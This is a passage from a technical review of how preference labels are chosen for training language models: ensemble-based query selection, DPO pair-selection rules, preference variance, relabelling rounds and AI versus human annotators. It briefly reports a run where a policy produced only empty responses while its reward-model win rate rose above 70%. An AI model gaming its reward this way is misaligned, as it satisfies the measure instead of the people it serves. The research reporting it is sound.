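Training 100 separate reward models of this size would take far too much computation, so the models share one large network that turns a prompt and response into features. Each model adds the outputs of two small networks, one that keeps its random starting weights and one that learns from the preference labels. The fixed random networks make the models' predictions differ on unfamiliar responses, and training reduces these differences where there are labels. This design, called an *epistemic neural network*, adds less than 5% to the number of parameters. The models can still share errors that come from the large network.

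One prompt asked whether a comment about getting water from food was positive or negative. The pair of responses with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral". The pair with the lowest was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and a preference between them would provide almost no information.

Asghari and colleagues simulated the annotator with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. They drew each choice at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities and used the same simulator to judge the final models on 1,000 new prompts. The experiment therefore shows how quickly a policy can learn the simulator's preferences, which may be more consistent than those of many different people.

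They compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Policy that writes the responses | Pair that the annotator sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline | The starting model | Two random responses |
| Periodic | A policy retrained after every 25,600 labels | Two random responses |
| Online | A policy updated after every 64 labels | Two random responses out of 16 |
| Information-directed | A policy updated after every 64 labels | The pair with the most disagreement out of 120 |

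Offline training needed more than 200,000 labels to match what the information-directed method achieved with 20,000. Asghari and colleagues also project that one million labels would match a billion offline labels, a 1,000-fold saving. They fitted win rates with the formula

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

where $n$ is the number of labels and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each algorithm. For the saving to grow from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed method as for offline training. That ratio would have to hold while the offline curve extends 5,000 times beyond the last measurement. The tenfold saving is a measured result, but the 1,000-fold saving is a guess about the shape of two curves.

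### Separating online updates from query choice

The tenfold saving comes from both updating the policy often and choosing queries well. Comparing the online and information-directed algorithms nearly isolates the effect of query choice, because both update the policy equally often. The information-directed method did better, but Asghari and colleagues did not quantify how much of the saving came from each source. The Salt newsletter's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP* interprets the results as showing that online and periodic training help but do not close the gap by themselves.

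The periodic algorithm can't help explain the result at 20,000 labels, because it first retrains after 25,600 labels. Until then, it collects the same kind of data as offline training.

Online training also differs from offline training in more than its fresh labels. Offline training updates the policy on random pairs of responses, while online training also uses the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. Online training also adds what Asghari and colleagues call an *affirmative nudge*. Without it, performance rose for a while and then collapsed.

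The nudge is a small positive number $\epsilon$ added to the training signal for each response. The signal is normally $p-\tfrac12$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that the response beats the other one. If $p=0.6$ for one response, the two signals are 0.1 and −0.1. With $\epsilon=0.02$, they become 0.12 and −0.08. This probably helps because lowering the probability of a weak response can raise the probability of a worse response that nobody has judged.

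In an earlier study from the same group, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) got the best results from *double Thompson sampling*, which draws two reward models from the ensemble and shows the annotator the response that each one scores highest. Choosing the most informative pair worked very well at first but later fell far behind. The language model in that study stayed fixed while the reward model learned, and double Thompson sampling kept the queries focused on good responses. In the 2026 system, the policy keeps them focused by supplying better responses as it improves, which may be why simple disagreement was enough.

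### Active selection for direct preference optimization

PILAF and similar methods change how a model generates responses for comparison in direct preference optimization (DPO). The methods in this section choose among responses that models have already generated.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* tested active selection in online DPO with four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and about 10,000 labels per run. The selection rule first picked prompts for which the model spread its probability over many responses, then picked the response pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. Reward models and models from the GPT-5 family annotated the pairs and judged the results.

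Random selection had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of 27 combinations of task, model and judge, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. With GPT-5 itself as the judge, the 7-billion-parameter model beat its starting version 54.7% of the time after random selection and 49.0% after active selection. Active selection also took 20 times as long per round of querying and training.

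Active selection did make some fragile runs more stable. Random selection sometimes caused a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to lose much of its general ability. Its scores on standard benchmarks fell by about 10 percentage points on average, with huge variation between runs. Active selection avoided this when certain weaker reward models provided the labels, though not on every task. In one run, the model ended up returning only empty responses while its win rate under the reward model rose above 70%.

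Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found that the choice of rule can matter a great deal. For each of about 60,000 prompts, they collected responses from 30 language models and chose two responses to compare, using a large language model as the annotator. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows gains over the starting model in percentage points.

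| How the two responses are chosen | Responses the annotator scores per prompt | Trained policy, average of four benchmarks | Reward model benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Greatest uncertainty about the winner | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Best under one sampled reward model, worst under another (DRTS) | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest gap on optimistic assumptions (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
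| Best and worst after scoring every response | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| A large Qwen model's response preferred to a small one's | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat policy differences under 0.8 points and reward-model differences under 2 points as noise. By these thresholds, choosing uncertain pairs was about as good as random selection for the reward model but worse for the policy. Double Thompson sampling, the best rule in 2024, was worse than random selection for both.

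The rules that selected for a large gap in quality did much better, producing better policies with 5,000 to 10,000 labels than random selection did with 60,000. More than half of DRTS's advantage over random selection came from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which another model judges the responses, but DRTS also scored higher on the other three benchmarks.

The labeling method in the last row always prefers the response of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to that of a 0.6-billion-parameter one, so it requires no annotator. It gave the best DPO average but by far the worst reward model, and its advantage did not carry over to two other training algorithms. With those algorithms, random selection also did well, but only on large datasets.

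### Why large gaps can beat near-ties

These results seem to contradict optimal design, in which near-ties between responses with very different features are the most informative comparisons. But optimal design aims to estimate a reward function from many noisy answers that all depend on the same weights, while the policies in *ActiveUltraFeedback* learned directly from individual pairs, most of them written by other models. If two strong responses are nearly tied, the label is often arbitrary, and DPO still lowers the probability of the one that lost. When one response is clearly better, the label is more reliable, so DPO is more likely to move the policy in the right direction.

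The kind of gap matters too. *Random Is Hard to Beat* tested selecting for large gaps in the policy's own implied reward and found no consistent benefit. A large implied gap means that the policy already strongly favours one response, so DPO has little left to learn if the annotator agrees. At an implied difference of 3, DPO gives the expected answer only about a tenth of the weight it gives an answer to a tie. Melikidze and colleagues predicted quality with a separate ensemble, which could find clear differences that the policy had not yet learned. This probably explains part of the disagreement, although the studies also differed in their response pools and training data.

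### Preference variance and the choice of prompts

A developer can also save labels by skipping prompts that teach little. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, score each prompt by

$$\operatorname{PVar}(x)=\operatorname{Var}_{y,y'}\left[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\right].$$

One method generates five responses to the prompt and uses one existing reward model to predict the winner of every pair. It then computes the variance of these predictions across pairs of responses, whereas disagreement is the variance across reward models for a single pair.

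Each pair counts in both orders, so the average prediction is always 0.5 and preference variance is the average of $(P-0.5)^2$. Two responses whose rewards differ by 0.2 give a variance of 0.0025, while a difference of 3 gives 0.20, close to the maximum of 0.25. High preference variance means that the reward model confidently predicts that some responses will be preferred to others, whereas entropy sampling selects for uncertain predictions. A question such as "Are you an AI assistant?" scores low because nearly all responses are equally good, while a request for help with hacking scores high because some responses comply and others refuse.

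Guo and colleagues present a theorem that the size of the DPO update for a prompt is at most proportional to the cube root of the prompt's preference variance. As stated, the theorem can't be right at the start of training. It defines the variance using the policy's implied reward, which is zero for every response at that point, so the bound would be zero and training could never begin.

The idea does work if the variance comes from the probabilities that generate the labels. Let $g$ be the gradient of a response's log-probability. At the start, the average update for a prompt is proportional to

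$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'}\left[\left(P(y\succ y')-\tfrac12\right)(g_y-g_{y'})\right],$$

and its size is at most $\beta G\sqrt{\operatorname{PVar}(x)}$, where $G$ is the largest possible length of $g_y-g_{y'}$. When $P$ is close to 0.5 for every pair, contradictory labels cancel out. A high variance allows a large update but doesn't guarantee one.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on half of the prompts from two datasets, with a reward model providing the labels. Training on prompts with high preference variance gave length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 that were 0.2 to 3.4 points higher than training on random prompts. Xie and colleagues found that changing the random seed can shift such win rates by 3 to 4 points, so no single result is convincing. But the average was at least as high as with random selection on all three measures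 in all four combinations of model and dataset, which suggests a small real benefit.

Guo and colleagues also trained a model on only the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance, about 6,000 prompts. It reached a win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for training on the full dataset. They didn't compare it with training on a random 10%, so the result doesn't show how much the selection mattered. Guo and colleagues describe the labels as human, but Melikidze and colleagues say language models judged the responses in UltraFeedback.

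Nie and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about prompts for reinforcement learning. When they chose prompts with low average predicted reward, role-play and romantic conversations were four times as common as they should have been, because the reward model gave lower scores to long conversations. Choosing prompts whose responses varied widely in predicted reward was a better way to find difficult prompts.

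The main selection experiments compare as follows:

| Study | What it chooses | Trained model | Labels | Annotator | Effect compared with random selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asghari and colleagues | Pairs | 9B | 20,000 | Simulator trained on human feedback | Higher win rate than online training with random pairs |
| *Random Is Hard to Beat* | Prompts, then pairs | 1.7B–7B | 10,000 | Reward models and GPT-5 models | Lower average win rate in 17 of 27 tests |
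| Melikidze and colleagues, DRTS | Pairs | 8B | 60,000 | Language model | 8.1 points higher |
| Melikidze and colleagues, greatest uncertainty | Pairs | 8B | 60,000 | Language model | 3.0 points lower |
| Guo and colleagues | Prompts | 7B and 8B | About 16,500 or 30,000 | Reward model | 0.2 to 3.4 points higher |

### Repeated labelling rounds

The simplest way to keep up with a changing policy is to label its latest responses after each round of training. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described updating their reward models and policies about once a week with fresh human feedback. Meta used five rounds for Llama 2 in 2023.

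Between January 2024 and April 2025, Nie and colleagues produced 15 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model while trained annotators compared responses. In *static* comparisons, annotators judged the end of a recorded conversation. In *interactive* ones, they chatted with the character and compared two responses at each turn. The table shows how often reward models predicted the preferred response in four batches of data from 2024.

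| Batch | Static: September reward model | Static: model trained on data including this batch | Interactive: September reward model | Interactive: model trained on data including this batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September | 72.5% | 72.5% | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| October | 57.2% | 72.1% | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| November | 55.8% | 72.5% | 50.0% | 62.8% |
| December | 57.5% | 74.2% | 51.3% | 66.9% |

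The September reward model was hardly better than chance on later interactive data. Adding each new batch raised accuracy on that batch without much reducing accuracy on earlier ones, so the old labels remained useful.

Gradual changes in the policy can't explain the whole drop. Accuracy fell sharply in the next batch and then stayed about the same for two months, whereas gradual changes should have lowered it further with each batch. The batches probably also differed in characters, users and topics. A reward model can therefore need fresh labels even if the policy has changed little.

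A developer could decide when to stop training and collect more labels by checking how often the reward model rates a new version above its predecessor. In one failure, the reward model for user conversations rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but engagement depth fell by 2.9%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, rated version 12 higher only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. The threshold comes largely from one bad version, but it requires no extra labels.

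Shorter rounds keep the labels closer to the policy but require more retraining. Periodic training with 200,000 labels would retrain both models seven times before the last label arrived. Asghari and colleagues avoid this retraining by updating the existing models in small steps, but annotators must answer each batch of 64 queries before training can continue. A simulator can answer immediately, while human annotators would need to be on call.

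Some developers reuse old labels instead. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward model trained on human preference data from an earlier report. The developers used a relatively strong KL penalty to keep training stable. The penalty also limits how far the policy can move from behaviour that people have judged. Developers who reuse labels could also reweight the old comparisons, as OCRM does.

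### AI annotators and the cost of a label

Careful selection is worthwhile only if it costs less than the labels it saves. Suppose random selection needs $k$ times as many labels as active selection to reach the same result. If a label costs $c$ and choosing each query costs an extra $s$, active selection is cheaper when

$$s<(k-1)\,c.$$

If active selection halves the number of labels needed, choosing a query can cost as much as labelling it. If it saves only a sixth of the labels, so that $k=1.2$, choosing a query must cost less than a fifth as much as labelling it.

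This is easy to satisfy when people do the labelling. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, active selection added 172 seconds of computing to each round. If a round labelled 64 pairs, that is 2.7 seconds per label, much less than a person needs to read two long responses. An AI judge, however, may produce a label in that time. The method of Asghari and colleagues generates 32 responses for every label it collects. That is a small expense compared with a doctor's opinion, but it may be the main expense if a model provides the label.

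Cheap labels also make it possible to skip selection. A judge can score every response and pair the best with the worst, but Melikidze and colleagues found that this was no better than DRTS, which needed scores for two responses instead of 30. Both methods had to generate all 30 responses, which took a lot of computing, so DRTS saves much less when annotation is cheap.

More labels from an AI judge cannot correct the judge's errors. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which combined human and AI work to curate preference data, reports that three of its reward models agreed with human judgements 71% to 81% of the time. Training a policy on a million labels from such a model would teach it the model's preferences precisely, including those that people don't share. Smaller judges can be much worse. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) found that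 when small models labelled their own data, accuracy fell to chance on subjective datasets.

It therefore makes sense for the AI judge to answer most queries and for people to check a carefully chosen subset. Suppose a judge labels 100,000 pairs and gets 20% of them wrong. People checking 1,000 random pairs would correct about 200 labels. If a selection rule could find 1,000 pairs on which the judge is wrong 60% of the time, people would correct about 600. Disagreement between judges could help find such pairs, but some random checks are still necessary to reveal errors that the judges share.

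Developers can also save labels by having only one human reviewer judge each pair. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs, then trained one reward model on a single random answer per pair and another only on the pairs with unanimous answers. Both models were about 71% accurate on test pairs with unanimous answers. The first needed only a third of the labels, so a developer could use the rest for new pairs. For testing, however, single answers were too noisy to show that training had improved the reward model at all.

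Some developers now collect no new labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026) used an existing Skywork reward model to score every response that the policy produced during training. It took the prompts from a public preference dataset and ignored the dataset's human labels. Scoring fresh responses keeps the rewards up to date with the policy, but their accuracy depends on whether the comparisons used to train the Skywork model cover the kinds of responses that the new policy learns to write. Skywork's developers collected those comparisons for other purposes.
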